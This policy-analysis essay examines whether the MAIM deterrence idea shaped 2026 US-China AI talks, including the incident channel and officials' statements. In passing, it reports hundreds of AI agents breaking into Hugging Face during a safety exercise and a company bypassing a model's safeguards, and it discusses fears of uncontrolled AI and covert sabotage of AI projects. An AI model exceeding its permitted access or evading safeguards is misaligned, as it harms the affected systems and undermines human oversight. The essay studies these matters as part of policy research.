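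Jake Sullivan, former President Biden's national security adviser, said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue his talks with China on AI. He said they had not seemed interested, but "that's all changed in the past few weeks". "Superintelligence Strategy" had been public for fourteen months by then. If it had already convinced the White House that a rival's AI project could threaten national survival, officials would have had reason to approach Beijing sooner, so Mythos explains the timing much better.

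The idea of an emergency channel also predates MAIM. American and Chinese officials discussed one in 2023 at a meeting in Woodside, California. Talks in Switzerland the following year went badly. Four attendees said the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. The two governments still reached their agreement on AI and nuclear weapons that November.

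Step 1 of the MAIM argument relies partly on governments fearing AI that nobody controls, but China's delegates in Switzerland did not seem to share that fear in 2024. Sullivan also said that the Chinese naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. Negotiators would meet the same suspicion if they asked China to open its datacentres to inspection.

In June a US government order led to the brief shutdown of two American AI models. This account comes from a commentator's newsletter, Johnson's *Open the Pod Bay Doors, Mythos* (2026), which is a weak source. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barred all foreign nationals from using them, reportedly because another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched the models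 off for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls two and a half weeks later.

If Johnson's account is right, the episode resembles the paper's nonproliferation policy more than MAIM, although Lutnick's order shut out even citizens of allied countries. The order applied to models that Anthropic had finished, while MAIM concerns the projects that will produce more powerful systems. From Johnson's description, Anthropic could have kept training its next model throughout.

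### The incident channel and the dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The White House announced the details on 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington. The two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and have a communication channel for "SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

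The agreement's name makes it sound closer to the paper than it is. Trump dislikes the term AI and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, as ChinaTechNews explains in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese government's version of the agreement refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". Hendrycks and colleagues use "superintelligence" much more narrowly. Searching the administration's recent statements for the word will therefore turn up many passages about ordinary AI, which are not evidence that officials have read the paper.

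Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cited AI agents behaving in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups as the reasons for a channel, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. The White House announcement did not specify which agencies would run the channel or which incidents would require its use.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several analysts' views on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.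 Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, included accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also aims to prevent misreadings, and proposes an agreed escalation ladder to keep a government from mistaking sabotage for the start of a war. A channel designed for this would carry messages about attacks on AI projects, perhaps including the attacker's explanation of how far it meant to go. Bessent and the analysts mostly describe using a channel for accidents and crimes. Sisson comes closest to MAIM by including deliberate attacks, but she means attacks carried out with AI, not attacks on AI projects.

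The channel could still help to stabilise MAIM, like the military hotline proposed in the Brookings talks. But any emergency line lets a government ask questions before it retaliates. Washington and Moscow set one up for this reason in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The channel is a parallel measure, and the 2023 talks and the 2026 break-ins are enough to explain it.

The table compares the paper's stabilising measures with accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed in September and November.

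| Measure in the paper | What accounts of the two meetings report |
|---|---|
| A clear escalation ladder, so that nobody misreads an act of sabotage | No ladder, but an incident channel meant mainly for other purposes |
| Agreement on which AI projects are unacceptable | Nothing |
| Mutual observation or inspection | No access to sites, though Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing models |
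| An understanding not to fortify datacentres | Nothing |
| Large datacentres away from cities | Nothing |

Bessent described his aims for the talks on 10 November, in a speech reported by The Straits Times in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also hoped to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Sharing these practices would make both countries' AI somewhat safer, but it would do little for MAIM, because officials can share a testing method without revealing what they are building or how close they are to finishing it.

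### What the talks had produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This is the most concrete result reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and it rests on Bessent's account alone. BigGo Finance, an aggregator, reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the two leaders had also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but did not explain what these were. On the day of the meeting, the two sides still had to settle how the incident channel would work, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again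 in Miami in mid-December.

The agreement on military decisions extends the 2024 agreement on nuclear command. It also resembles proposals from the unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua, and neither it nor those proposals would restrict MAIM much. The talks began in October 2019, according to CISS, long before MAIM was proposed.

The other American statements that week were about keeping the country's lead in AI. Trump told the leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States led the world in super intelligence and opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also said the technology had some bad elements and needed careful management. The Commerce Department had just further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers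 rent in datacentres abroad. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Bessent's argument differs from MAIM because he expects safety to come from American superiority, while Hendrycks and his co-authors expect it to come from each side's ability to stop the other. They also want the United States to compete, but a government that relied on MAIM would have to consider how large a lead China would tolerate. Bessent did not raise that question in these remarks.

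Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, suggested that the results were modest because America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult. He thought September's agreement might be near the limit of what the relationship could support. Even the paper's less threatening ideas, such as mutual inspection, would require far more trust than a telephone line does.

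A news search found no officials or negotiators who had cited the paper in connection with the talks. One search is weak evidence that none did, because a negotiator is more likely to mention a theory of deterrence in an internal briefing than to a reporter. Still, Mythos was the kind of occasion Hendrycks had been waiting for, and the ideas officials took up in public, an emergency line and human control of weapons, were familiar from earlier talks.

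### Chinese officials and scholars

On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published a long article on AI and national security in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine of the country's internet regulator. The intelligence service he runs would probably help carry out any covert attack on a foreign AI project and help protect Chinese ones. Bloomberg's report, republished in Business Standard as *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), described the article as one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI.

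Chen identified six major risks, according to Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026). He put "public-opinion wars" at the top of the list, in which hostile forces use fake images, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and divide Chinese society. He warned that AI is getting better at finding flaws in computer systems, and that foreign intelligence agencies could use it to collect secrets. He also wrote that countries with an advantage in AI might cite national security to impose technology controls and "monopolize" standards.

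The head of China's secret services named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as new threats to China's cybersecurity, according to Dima's summary of a Guardian report (*Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea*, 2026). Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, took the article as evidence that Beijing sees foreign AI models as an active threat.

Chen clearly fears what finished American AI models can already do to China's computers and politics, whereas MAIM depends on fear of a future superintelligence. His remedies are domestic. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) describes his main request as a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks. Nothing in these accounts suggests that China should threaten American projects or expect the United States to threaten Chinese ones. His warnings about critical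 infrastructure do not count as an echo of MAIM, for the same reason that similar American warnings do not.

The opening of the article, in David Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, supports Mazarr's view that Chinese officials mostly see a gradual contest. Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" but emphasises self-reliance, practical applications and the integration of AI into national development. In April he had treated military AI as a major front in that rivalry, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). In September he added that the country with better algorithms for finding targets could gain the initiative on the battlefield, a view that gives him good reason to want more AI soon.

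None of the accounts mentions MAIM, but a news summary could easily omit a passing reference. Only the full Chinese text would show whether Chen discusses it.

Chinese reactions to the American calls for a slowdown that month suggest how Beijing might receive MAIM if Washington proposed it. Global Times, a state newspaper, called Dario Amodei's essay a Cold War manual aimed at China and said its real purpose was to preserve American dominance. The accusation was easier to make because Amodei had also asked for tighter chip controls. MAIM's American authors openly borrow from Cold War ideas and support the same controls, so China's state press could easily treat MAIM the same way.

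By November, Xi was telling Trump that the two countries should cooperate to always keep AI under human control. This is a considerable change from the Chinese delegation's attitude in Switzerland, and it brings China's public position nearer to half of step 1, the danger from AI that escapes control. But Xi proposed communication and coordination, and did not suggest that either country should stop the other's projects.

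In February 2026, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed the dangers of superintelligence, in the paper's sense of the word, with a commentator from People's Daily. China Daily published the interview in English as *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026). It was prompted by an open letter calling for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence, a proposal close to the moratorium strategy that Hendrycks and his co-authors reject. The interview shows that Chinese state media were willing to discuss superintelligence as a danger, so a Chinese debate about MAIM would be possible. Finding out whether one exists would require a proper search of Chinese journals.

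British and European government and parliamentary texts have also not yet been searched, so it is unknown how those governments and parliaments have received MAIM. Britain and France would be interesting cases because both have intelligence services that could take part in deterrence, though neither has a leading AI project that could be much of a target for it.

### Threats that governments keep secret

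Governments preparing to sabotage a rival's AI projects would not publish their plans. Hendrycks and colleagues give two precedents: the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and decades later the Stuxnet computer worm attacked Iran's uranium enrichment. Historians learned about the American deliberations mainly from files that stayed classified for many years, and no government has officially admitted to Stuxnet. Official speeches from either period would have revealed very little about the planning.

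Deterrence is harder to keep secret than sabotage, because a threat deters a rival only if the rival knows about it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to attack AI projects must be "common knowledge". They also point out that training runs often go wrong on their own, so sabotage can be mistaken for an ordinary failure. A state that only wanted to delay its rival could therefore sabotage a project without revealing that it had done so.

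The public silence is therefore slightly better evidence that governments are not practising this kind of deterrence than that they are not preparing sabotage. It is still weak evidence, because the warning only has to reach the rival's leaders. One president could warn another in a private meeting, and the published accounts of the meeting would not reveal it.
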